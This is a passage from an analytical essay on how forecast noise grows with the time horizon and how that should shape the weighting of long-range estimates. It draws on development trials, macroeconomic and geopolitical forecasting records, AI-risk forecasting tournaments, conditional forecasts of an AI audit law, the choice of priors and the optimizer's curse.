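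Seven of the eight trials ended within 12 years, so all the predictions with horizons between 12 and 20 years come from a single trial, of deworming in Kenya.

### Problems with the errors themselves

Bernard assumes that a prediction with a horizon of zero has no error, and he fits his regressions without a general intercept. In the regression without question fixed effects, this forces the line through zero, so any error already present at horizon zero is counted as growth and makes the slope too steep. Fixed effects avoid this problem by giving each question its own starting level, but his calculation of the weights leaves those levels out.

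They can't all be negligible. The errors have a variance of about 0.018, which would take 20 years to build up if it came only from the horizon, at 0.0009 a year. So much of the noise was probably present at short horizons too. If all of it was, the weight on a prediction for next year would be 74% instead of 98%, but the weight would fall to 10% only 20 years sooner, in year 541 instead of year 561. As in Webb's comparison, leaving out the initial error makes near-term predictions look more reliable than they are.

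A more serious problem is that the errors don't behave like the noise in the model. The formula for D(t) assumes that noise is independent of the true effect, so that large effects are as likely to be overestimated as underestimated. But when Bernard and colleagues plotted predictions against measured effects, the average slope was 0.3, so a programme with a measured effect of 0.3 standard deviations had a predicted effect of about 0.09. These predictions have already shrunk, and adding 0.047 to all of them brings this one only to about 0.14. A weight below one would then shrink it again.

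Some of that slope may be an artefact, since random error in the measured effects also flattens the line. Plotting the prediction error against the measured effect was meant to rule this out, but it can't, because the slope of that plot is always the first slope minus one.

In an earlier talk, Bernard described a trial in Colombia that paid students to stay in school and offered one group a further $300 for enrolling in higher education. Twelve years later, the offer had had a positive effect. The surrogate index came close to the measured results when it used data on higher-education enrolment after eight years. With only data on earlier secondary-school enrolment, it predicted effects near zero and was far off. Bernard concluded that the method works over four or five years but becomes unreliable at about ten, and he advised scepticism about anyone's ability to predict effects 50 or 100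 years ahead. The rate he later estimated implies a weight of 38% in year 100.

The two views are easier to reconcile given how the method fails. If the early outcomes contain no information about the late one, the model predicts the same late outcome for everybody, and therefore an effect of zero for every programme. The error is then the true effect with its sign reversed. After correction for the average, the variance of these errors equals the variance of the true effects, 0.054, no matter how distant the date. With a noise variance of 0.054, the formula gives a weight of one half to a prediction that has no information about the late outcome.

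Noise that grows by 0.0009 a year reaches 0.054 in year 60. After that, the straight line gives larger errors than a surrogate index with no information would have. The line could still fit other kinds of prediction, such as a calculation that multiplies guesses together and can miss by any amount, but its slope would have to come from records of that kind of prediction.

The choice of trials probably also makes noise appear to grow more slowly than it does. Chen and Ritzwoller cite a systematic review in which only a small proportion of development trials evaluated long-term effects. Researchers usually pay for a long follow-up when they have found a significant early effect and expect it to last, and such effects are easier to predict. Some of the prediction algorithms that Bernard and colleagues tested also produce no prediction when none of the early outcomes is informative enough, so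 the data from those algorithms leave out the hardest cases.

### Evidence from economic forecasts and online experiments

Economies have much longer records than trials do. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 series of about 150 years each, covering ten variables such as income growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. They fitted six statistical models to an initial 48 years of data and predicted the average value over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They then repeated this, moving forward one year each time.

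They judged the models mainly by calibration. Each forecast came with a range that should contain the actual outcome 68% of the time, and they counted how often it did. Calibration isn't the same as accuracy, since a very wide range can be perfectly calibrated. But it is close to what an analyst needs for D(t), because she can weight a signal correctly even when the forecast is imprecise, as long as she knows how imprecise it is.

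The best model depended on the type of variable. Income growth and inflation tend to return to an average, and a model built around this tendency did well. Interest rates tend to drift, and the best model for them was a random walk, which treats each year's change as independent of earlier changes. The table shows the share of outcomes that fell within the predicted range for the median series, with the range for the middle half of all series in brackets.

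| Years ahead | Variables that return to an average | Variables that wander |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West conclude that forecasters can have reasonably calibrated models for horizons of up to 25 years, but Lunsford and West found none that was well calibrated at 50. For wandering variables, the spread between series is already wide at 25 years, and their favourable conclusion relies on a further check of the whole forecast distribution.

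The failure at 50 years is partly due to a lack of data. A 150-year record, with 48 years set aside for the first fit, has room for only two 50-year periods that don't overlap. A perfectly calibrated model making two independent predictions would get both right 46% of the time, one right 44% of the time, and neither right 10% of the time. Its median score would be 50%, and the middle half of its scores would run from 50% to 100%, a spread about as wide as those in the table's last row. The countries also add less information than the same number of independent records would, because they went through the same world wars and depression. So we can't infer that forecasters become badly calibrated somewhere between 25 and 50 years, because even some of the best-recorded quantities in the world don't have a long enough history to test this.

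The two kinds of variable also differ in how their noise grows. In a random walk, the error variance grows in proportion to the horizon, as in the linear model. If a variable keeps returning to a stable average, the error variance for a single distant year levels off. Both patterns can occur together, as errors about one distant year's growth rate may level off while errors about the level of income, which accumulates every year's growth, keep increasing. An analyst who assumes linear noise for all of an intervention's effects is probably wrong about some of them.

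These forecasts are of what will happen, however, not of the difference an intervention makes. An economist who fails to foresee a recession will overestimate income both with and without a training programme, so much of the error cancels when she subtracts one estimate from the other. But a forecast of a country's income that is accurate to within a few per cent is too imprecise to show the effect of a programme that changes income by a hundredth of a per cent. Noise in economic forecasts could therefore be much larger than noise in predictions of a programme's effects, or much smaller as a share of the quantity being predicted.

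Online companies provide more direct tests, because they run many experiments and can wait for the results. In a 2020 test, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* compared surrogate estimates with actual revenue over 18 months, and the estimates were indistinguishable from the measured effect after the first month. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) covers 200 experiments at Netflix and concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the gain from running more, shorter experiments outweighs the loss of reliability. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* tested a version of the surrogate method for treatments that continue over time. It did better than existing methods on two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each.

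In this industry, early outcomes are often measured very soon. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of company practice, defines a short-run effect as one measured after seven days or the length of a typical experiment. Some of its participants also used "surrogate index" for a much simpler method, such as multiplying the early effect on a metric by a conversion factor. Successes of this kind are good evidence that the method can work when data is plentiful and the product is stable, but they provide almost no evidence about how noise grows over decades.

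*A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) derives a range of possible long-run effects, rather than a single estimate, for cases where the surrogacy assumption may fail. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes an alternative for cases where something unrecorded affects the outcomes. Both approaches still need a dataset that includes the late outcome.

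### Using the rate for AI safety

That requirement is the main obstacle to using the surrogate index for AI safety. The index might work up to a point for the grant that trains forty researchers. A foundation could look at people who entered the field ten years ago, fit a model that predicts who is still doing safety research from what they were doing after two years, and apply it to the new trainees. The two groups might not be comparable, because AI safety was a tiny field ten years ago and an early job in it may have meant something different. But the foundation could eventually check the predictions against how many trainees were still doing safety research after ten years.

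No catastrophe of the kind the audit law is meant to prevent has happened, so nobody can calculate a surrogate index for the law's effect on that risk or measure how quickly predictions of the effect get worse. An analyst who uses 1/60 for the law is using a number estimated from studies of cash grants and deworming pills.

What she borrows is a ratio, so it could be wrong in either direction. AI companies and governments change faster than the lives of people in rural Kenya, which would make noise grow faster and the ratio larger. But the effects of AI safety work may also vary much more from one intervention to another than the effects of cash grants do, which would make the prior variance larger and the ratio smaller. (Whether the prior variance should stay the same at every horizon is a separate dispute.)

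Rethink Priorities acknowledges that forecasts about existential risk might give quite different results from development trials. Bernard suggests the model could also suit quantities that contribute to AI risk and can be extrapolated from existing data, such as computing power, spending and benchmark scores. Forecasters could check their predictions of those quantities within a few years and learn how fast their errors grow. They would still have to estimate separately how much an audit law changes any of those quantities, and how much that changes the risk.

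## Asking forecasters: accuracy at long range and the effects of AI policies

A surrogate index can't estimate the effect of the audit law, so a funder who wants a number has to ask people. The weight their answers deserve depends on how well people forecast over decades and how much of that ability carries over to estimating a law's effect.

### Why old forecasts teach little

Muehlhauser (2019) examined predictions made decades ago to find out how accurate long-range forecasts are. The resulting report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, was *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which concluded that it is difficult to learn much from old forecasts.

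Many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which could mean a single universal vaccine or several widely used ones. Others are precise but hard to check. One from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the two sources that might settle it have figures only for other years.

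Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. There is rarely a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, to show whether the questions were easy. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts to avoid some of these problems, but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

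Funders can easily repeat these mistakes. Muehlhauser says that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts are imprecise because stating exactly what matters to a grant takes too much work. A forecast that thirty of the forty trainees will be doing useful safety research in ten years can't be checked until somebody decides what counts as useful.

### What happens after the first year

The psychologist Philip Tetlock co-led the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA. Its most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. Most of its questions were about events only one to six months ahead, but Muehlhauser cites unpublished data on longer-range forecasts, which roughly measure how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better,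 and about as well as they did at 125 days.

Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly at longer horizons. But the evidence is weak, because only questions that stayed open for more than a year can have a forecast at 375 days, and those questions may have been easier. The measure also treats forecasts of 55% and 95% as the same.

Tetlock had already asked much longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a bigger project on expert judgment. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, once the last 25-year questions had come due. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10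 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. They spent only about a minute on each country.

The score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The table compares the forecasters with a rule that always predicts the share of cases that actually changed. The rule has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that share in advance.

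| Years ahead | Nuclear status: base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts | Borders: base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the forecasters' error grew by 0.002 a year for nuclear status and 0.005 a year for borders. But the base-rate rule's error grew too, because more countries change in 25 years than in five. So some of the growth comes from outcomes varying more, and doesn't show that the forecasters knew less.

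A better measure is the share of the base-rate rule's error that the forecasters removed. In the normal model, this share equals D(t) for someone who has already combined signal and prior correctly. On borders, the forecasters removed about a third of the error at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth at 25 years. On nuclear status, the easier topic, experts removed about two thirds at 10 years and half at 25. Bernard's rate of 1/60 a year would give 71% at 25 years, more than the experts achieved on nuclear status. These shares are rough because they come from scores rounded to two decimals and yes-or-no outcomes don't follow a bell curve.

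Experts were better than non-experts at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting border changes. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% among non-experts. But only three countries in the study acquired them: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon as separate observations, which probably overstates the evidence.

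Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that a sceptic could attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period. Few people would call AI slow-moving, so 25-year forecasts about it are likely to be less accurate.

The study also shows why it is hard to judge forecasts of catastrophe by track record. In 1997, the proliferation experts gave an 11% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues point out that one run of history can't show whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

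### Forecasting effects instead of events

All of those were state forecasts. Before he joined Rethink Priorities, Bernard collected counterfactual forecasts. He described the plan in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, posted on Manifund, a site where people fund small projects. Forecasters saw the early results of seven trials, typically from two years after the start, and predicted the effects after 5 to 10 years. Bernard used trials whose long-run results were about to arrive, so he could check the predictions within months.

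He already had academics and lay people, and raised $3,000 to pay superforecasters $50 an hour. He had been 75% sure of recruiting thirty of them if he got the money. He spent $1,100, enough for about eleven people at two hours each, and decided he should have offered at least twice as much.

The finished study has 25,980 forecasts from 511 people. Experienced forecasters and academics both beat lay people. Experienced forecasters also beat academics on a score that uses the whole range of effects a person considers likely. In his report to his Manifund backers, Bernard found no significant difference between these two groups when he scored only their central estimates, which suggests that the forecasters' advantage came from judging their own uncertainty better.

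All three groups were overconfident, which can lead an analyst to give their forecasts too much weight. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is as large as the standard deviation of the prior, so the correct weight for her forecast is 50%. If she claims that her typical error is half that size, an analyst who believes her will underestimate the noise variance by a factor of four and use a weight of 80%.

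More discouragingly, neither experienced forecasters nor academics consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Giving people randomly chosen advice on forecasting, or more detail about the programme or the place, didn't measurably help either.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed forecasts for 100 research projects and found that the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect, although forecasters overestimated effects on average. Bernard's surrogate index underestimated them, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction to both. Forecasters who worked in the relevant field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A funder who gives extra weight to the most confident AI safety researcher may therefore end up with less accurate forecasts.

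### The record on AI

The best-known forecasts of AI risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts, exchanged arguments for months, and revised their answers, but the arguments did little to close the gap between the two groups on AI. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert with 3%.

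Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also included short-run questions. In 2025 the institute checked the ones whose outcomes were known and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. On three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given a 7% to 20% chance of AI reaching the level it did, and experts 21% to 44%.

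These four questions are only weak evidence that the experts' 3% deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because they are closely related and so are more like one surprise than four. Over all the short-run questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no meaningful relationship between a person's short-run accuracy and their view of the long-run risk, so the short-run record gives little help in choosing between the two estimates.

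*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on the institute's current panel is still substantially underestimating progress. If all the forecasters err in the same direction, averaging more forecasts won't correct the error. An analyst could compensate by moving her forecast for a capability to an earlier date, but that alone wouldn't tell her how dangerous the capability is or whether an audit law would make it safer.

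*the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay on the early results of a forecasting tournament, argues that long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions. This seems too strong for Tetlock's 25-year questions, on which people beat the base rate. The claim is harder to dismiss for forecasts of extinction by 2100, which have no base rate to compare against and cannot yet be scored.

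### Asking about a policy

Researchers often use the conditional method to estimate a policy's effect on risk. They ask forecasters for the chance of a catastrophe if a government adopts the policy and the chance if it doesn't, then subtract one from the other.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), also from the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of the best attempts to apply this to AI safety measures. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median fell to 0.4% when experts also assumed that developers would keep such models proprietary and protect them against misuse, and that governments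 would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders.

At face value, the safeguards reduce annual risk by 1.1 percentage points, which is nearly all the risk that AI adds. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that a model already had.

Subtracting medians can mislead even when everybody answers carefully. Suppose three experts put the risk without a safeguard at 1%, 2% and 9%, and the risk with it at 0.5%, 1.8% and 2%. The median falls by 0.2 percentage points, but the average reduction is 2.6 points, nearly all of it from the third expert. A funder who wants the expected benefit needs the difference between each expert's two estimates.

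She also needs to know how much people disagree about the baseline risk. In another of the institute's projects, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks trying to resolve their disagreement. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Even if both groups agreed that an audit law would cut this risk by a tenth, that would mean a reduction of 2 percentage points for the worried group and 0.012 for the sceptics, which differ by a factor of more than 160.

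### The noise in a difference

Most interventions are far smaller than the safeguards in the biorisk study. Suppose the audit law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, from 3% to 2.99%. A forecaster estimates both risks, each with a typical error of 1 point. As with the economist's forecasts, any error common to both estimates cancels when she subtracts. If the two errors have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, then

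error in the difference = σ × √[2 × (1 − ρ)]

Even with a correlation of 0.99, the error is √0.02, or about 0.14 points, which is fourteen times as large as the effect.

| Correlation between the two errors | Error in the difference (percentage points) | Error as a multiple of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 141 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| 0.99995 | 0.01 | 1 |

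Suppose an analyst's prior for the effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 points. At a correlation of 0.99, the noise has 200 times the variance of her prior, so she gives the forecast a weight of 1/201. If the forecaster reports that the law cuts the risk by 0.2 points, her estimate moves only from zero to 0.001 points.

Asking more people helps less than one might hope. It would take 200 forecasters with independent errors to bring the error down to 0.01 points, the size of the effect. If the errors of any two forecasters correlate at just 0.1, which is likely when they read the same papers, no number of forecasters will bring it below 0.045 points. (Rounding may destroy the signal before any of this matters. Tetlock's forecasters could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.)

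The formula also suggests one reason why the noise in a counterfactual forecast might grow with the horizon. The worlds with and without the law are nearly identical on the day it passes, but then diverge. If the correlation between the errors in the two state forecasts falls from 0.99 to 0.9 over some decades, the noise variance of the difference rises tenfold, even if neither forecast gets any worse. Measurements of how quickly state forecasts deteriorate, like Tetlock's, would not detect this increase.

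Subtraction is less of a problem for large effects. If a treaty would halve a 3% risk, the effect is 1.5 points, and an error of 0.14 points is about a tenth of that. The errors might correlate less, since a world with such a treaty would differ more from one without it, but even at a correlation of 0.9, the effect would be more than three times as large as the error. So the conditional method is better suited to comparing large packages of policies than to valuing one grant.

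### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Two conditional forecasts, one assuming an audit law passes and one assuming it doesn't, can both be accurate and still give the wrong estimate of the law's effect. Legislatures may pass the law after a frightening accident, and a world that has had one is probably more dangerous than a world that hasn't.

Say there are two kinds of world, equally likely. In the alarming kind, the risk of catastrophe is 8% without the law and 6% with it. In the calm kind, it is 2% without the law and 1.5% with it. The law therefore cuts the risk by a quarter everywhere. But the legislature passes it in 80% of alarming worlds and only 20% of calm ones, so

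risk if the law passes = 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 5.1%

risk if it does not pass = 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.2%

The law lowers the risk by 1.25 points on average. But a funder who subtracts the forecaster's exactly correct figures, 5.1% with the law and 3.2% without it, will conclude that it raises the risk by 1.9 points. The bias can also go the other way. If laws mostly pass where developers are already careful, a law that has no effect will appear to reduce the risk.

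Scoring can't fix this, because it rewards forecasters for answering the question as asked. A forecaster who reported the true causal effect instead would score worse on average.

Forecasts that rely on evidence from earlier policies face a further problem. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (Forastiere, 2024) considers both confounding and whether an effect in a past sample would carry over to a new population in the future. Even sound evidence that audits worked on the AI developers of the 2020s might be of little use in predicting how audits would affect those of the 2040s.

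### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that a coin flip decides whether the law passes, with everything up to that day held fixed, rather than ask about worlds where it passes. This question is directly about the law's causal effect, and careful forecasters may well answer it better. But no legislature will decide a law by coin flip, so nobody can score the answers. A foundation that fills some training places by lottery, however, can ask for forecasts of the winners' and losers' careers and score both.

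Another approach is to ask forecasters about outcomes nearer than the catastrophe, such as how many developers will submit to outside audits by 2030 with and without the law, or how many dangerous faults the auditors will find. These questions resolve soon, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes, and the law's effects on these outcomes are larger relative to the noise.

Forecasters must still estimate how the intermediate outcome affects the risk of catastrophe. Suppose everyone correctly predicts that the law will raise the share of developers with outside audits from 40% to 70%. One expert thinks that auditing all developers instead of none would cut the risk by 0.1 points, and another thinks it would cut it by 1 point. If the benefit is proportional to the share audited, the law would cut the risk by 0.03 points on the first estimate and 0.3 on the second, so the answer is still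 uncertain by a factor of ten. The law might also affect the risk in ways that the audit count misses, which is the surrogacy problem again. For instance, it might drive some developers abroad.

The results of the 2022 tournament offer little support for using success on near-term questions to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. In Tetlock's study, the proliferation experts did better than the others at 10 and 25 years, but the two groups gave almost the same probability of nuclear war within a century (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had the better record makes little difference to that estimate.

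For questions that can never be scored, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for how closely they predict the answers of another group of skilled forecasters. In a test on the effects of Covid policies, separate groups gave similar estimates. The method gives people a reason to think hard about a counterfactual question and should reduce careless errors. However, it can't reveal an error that both groups share, and in 2022 the superforecasters and the experts both predicted slower AI progress than occurred.

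## How the choice of prior changes the result

The weight on a forecast depends on the prior as well as on the forecaster's errors. So far the prior has mostly been the one that Webb used and Rethink Priorities adopted, a bell curve around zero that is equally wide for every year, with each year updated separately. This prior is convenient, but an analyst could reasonably reject every part of it. If two analysts choose different priors, their estimates of an intervention's value can differ by a factor of ten or more, even if they have the same forecasts and agree on how fast noise grows.

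### A prior variance that changes with time

Let P(t) be the prior variance for the effect in year t. The weight on the signal is then

D(t) = P(t) ÷ [P(t) + f(t)]

so the weight depends on how fast the noise grows relative to the prior variance. The table applies this to Webb's emissions cut, which is worth 40,000 units at face value. As before, noise grows linearly and the weight is one half in year 60. The prior variance starts to change only after that.

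| Prior variance after year 60 | Weight in year 600 | Weight in year 6,000 | Posterior value of the emissions cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to the noise | 50% | 50% | 20,000 |
| Grows with the square root of the noise | 24% | 9% | 10,000 |
| Stays constant | 9% | 1% | 4,200 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to the noise | 1% | 0.01% | 700 |

Webb's bed nets are worth roughly 4,600 units in every row, because most of their benefits come before year 60. So the emissions cut is worth more than four times as much as the bed nets in the first row but less than a sixth as much in the last.

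The result in the first row holds only if both variances grow at the same percentage rate. If they grow by the same amount each year and there is no noise at the start, the weight falls for a while. For example, if the prior variance starts at 1 and both variances gain 1/60 a year, the weight falls from 100% in year 0 to 52% in year 600, then levels off toward 50%.

### Whether it grows or falls

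Bernard held the prior variance constant for simplicity, but thought that it probably grows. He reasoned that someone who knows nothing about an intervention is even less sure of its long-run benefits than of its short-run ones. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the study, at first found it intuitive that the prior variance grows as fast as the noise. In that case, a longer horizon wouldn't reduce the weight at all, and he thought the whole result might depend on this. Bernard agreed that the prior deserved more work but was unsure that it mattered so much.

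In a later discussion, Grilo argued instead that the prior variance should fall as the time horizon grows, and that Bernard therefore overestimates how long signals keep their weight. Without any information, Grilo would guess that his actions can have a much greater effect in 10 years than in 10 million. He thinks most actions only bring forward something that would have happened anyway, as when Einstein gave the world relativity a few years or decades early.

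Bernard's reason is weaker than it looks, because growing uncertainty doesn't always change the weight as the formula suggests. Suppose an evaluator knows that the audit law does exactly 10 units of good this year, and that each later year brings a surprise that is equally likely to raise or lower the law's yearly benefit. Her forecast for year 100 may be far off, but her best guess is still 10, so she shouldn't shrink it. The surprises change the true effect, while the formula deals with errors in the signal that are unrelated to it.

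If the present effects of different laws have a variance of 100 and surprises add 1 a year, the correct weight in year 100 is 100%, but the formula gives 50% with a constant prior variance and 67% with a growing one. This is a problem for the assumption of linear noise, because the usual reason for making it is a steady stream of surprises. Forecast errors alone aren't enough to tell which came from surprises and which from mistakes. However, the correct weight can be estimated from a list of forecasts and outcomes, because it equals the slope of the line that best predicts outcomes from forecasts, whether the errors came from surprises or mistakes.

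Grilo's reason is plausible for the typical intervention. If the foundation hadn't trained its forty researchers, other people would probably have filled many of the same jobs within a few years. But variance depends heavily on rare large values. Suppose the effects of interventions have a variance of 1 in year 10, and that by year 10 million, 999 in every 1,000 interventions have no effect and the other has an effect of plus or minus 100. The variance is then 100² ÷ 1,000, or 10, so it has grown tenfold although nearly every effect has vanished. If that one remaining effect were only plus or minus 10, the variance would have fallen to 0.1.

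So Grilo could be right that effects usually fade and still be wrong about the variance. It depends on how common lasting effects are and how large they get, and twenty years of development trials can't settle that. (A prior made up mostly of zeros is also far from a bell curve, so the formula for D(t) would no longer apply.)

### A prior mean other than zero

Signals shrink toward the prior mean, so the same signal leads to a higher posterior mean if the prior mean is higher. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a signal of 1 whose noise has the same variance as the prior. A prior mean of 0 leads to a posterior mean of 0.5, and a prior mean of 0.5 leads to 0.75.

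Bernard defends a prior mean of zero for an intervention picked at random, partly because most social programmes don't work. But few funders pick at random. If somebody else has already selected the interventions for their high expected benefit, the funder's prior mean should be above zero. The person who selected them should have started with a mean much closer to zero.

How far the average effect is above zero depends on how well that person could judge proposals. A colleague might review a hundred proposals and pass on the ten with the highest signals. If the noise in the signals has the same variance as the prior, the true effects of those ten will average about 1.2 prior standard deviations above the mean. If the noise has nine times that variance, as it did for the audit law, they will average only about 0.55 standard deviations above it, even though the colleague was just as selective.

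A prior centred on zero shrinks estimates too much when the true mean is above zero. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a paper on estimating effects from experiments, draws true effects from a bell curve and analyses them with a prior mean that may be wrong. As the true mean rises, the estimates from a zero-centred prior get worse, while the raw estimates get better because selection distorts them less when true effects are large compared with the noise.

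Over a very long future, though, a positive prior mean can distort the estimate much more. Raising the prior mean from zero to 0.01 units a year increases the posterior value of the signal of 1 unit a year for a billion years from about 1,000 units to about 10 million, almost all of which comes from the prior. An analyst who wants a positive mean therefore has to decide how long it lasts. If a colleague chose the proposals for their likely results over the next ten years, that selection gives her hardly any reason to expect a benefit in year one million.

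### Counting the same belief twice

The formula assumes that the signal contains information that isn't already in the analyst's prior. Rethink Priorities warns that this may fail if the signal comes from a model that relies on her beliefs. An analyst who thinks AI is very dangerous will have a high prior for the value of the audit law. If she also enters her estimate of the danger into a cost-effectiveness model, the model's estimate of the law's value will be high too. The agreement doesn't confirm her prior, since an exaggerated view of the danger would have made both numbers too high.

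Bernard advises putting less weight on a signal whose error is positively correlated with the error in the prior mean. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9, the signal would normally get a weight of 10%. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best weight is about 1%. Positive correlation lowers the best weight whenever the signal is noisier than the prior, which will usually be the case at long horizons.

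An analyst should sometimes put more weight on a modeller's estimate because it already includes the prior. Suppose the raw evidence points to an effect of 1, the prior mean is 0, and the two deserve equal weight. A modeller who has combined them reports 0.5. An analyst who mistakes this for raw evidence will halve it again, to 0.25, when she should have left it at 0.5. She can't tell whether to give the number more or less weight without finding out how the modeller arrived at it.

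### Learning about distant years from near ones

An intervention's effects in different years are probably more closely related than they are in Webb's model. For example, a law that has made developers more careful for five years is more likely than other laws to still be doing so in year 50.

Suppose an intervention's effects at two dates each have a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of 1. The signal at each date is 1, with a noise variance of 0.1 at the near date and 10 at the far one. If the two effects are independent under the prior, the posterior mean for the far effect is 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09. If their prior correlation is 0.9, it is 0.82.

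Almost all of that increase comes from the near signal. With a correlation of 0.9, the posterior mean for the far date is

0.80 × near signal + 0.03 × far signal

so the forecast made specifically for the far date gets even less weight than before. The analyst does better to study the near effect and ask how long it will last. Gabaix and Laibson describe a similar strategy in an extension of their model, where people use the present value of something as a proxy for its future value. The proxy is better, and the agent discounts less, when values persist.

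With a correlation of 0.5, the far posterior mean is 0.49. With −0.9 it is about −0.77, so two favourable signals lead to a prediction of harm. The correlation could be negative if, for example, skipping safety tests gets useful AI products to market sooner but does harm later.

An analyst who lets effects correlate across years has to let the errors correlate too. A long-run model produces a signal for every year, and if the effects are closely related while the errors are independent, a few hundred very noisy signals average out to a precise one. Real errors aren't independent, because one wrong assumption about how AI companies respond to audits would make the forecast wrong in the same direction for every year.

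### The optimizer's curse

Funders usually estimate the impact of several interventions and support the one that looks best. This makes the winning estimate too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

If we estimate the value of ten equally good options, each with a noise of one standard deviation, the highest estimate will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the truth. The average excess is 0.85 standard deviations with three options, and *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two for thirty.

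*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, when estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the option a funder chooses is on average at least as high as its true value. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. So its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. With unbiased estimates, the best option's gap averages zero, so the chosen option's gap must average zero or more.

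Real differences between the options reduce the curse, because a clearly better option tends to rank first on its true value. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The uncorrected figures still appear in some sources, including Ben-Haim's notes.

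The overestimate is proportional to the noise, so it grows with the horizon. If the variance of the noise grows at Bernard's rate of 0.0009 a year, the best-looking of ten programmes with no effect would appear to have an effect of 0.15 standard deviations in year 10, 0.46 in year 100 and 1.46 in year 1,000. The average measured effect in his trials was about 0.1.

The next table assumes that the ten options do differ, with a prior variance of 1 at every date, and that noise again reaches the same variance in year 60.

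| Horizon in years | Winner's average signal | Winner's average true effect | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 60 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 540 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
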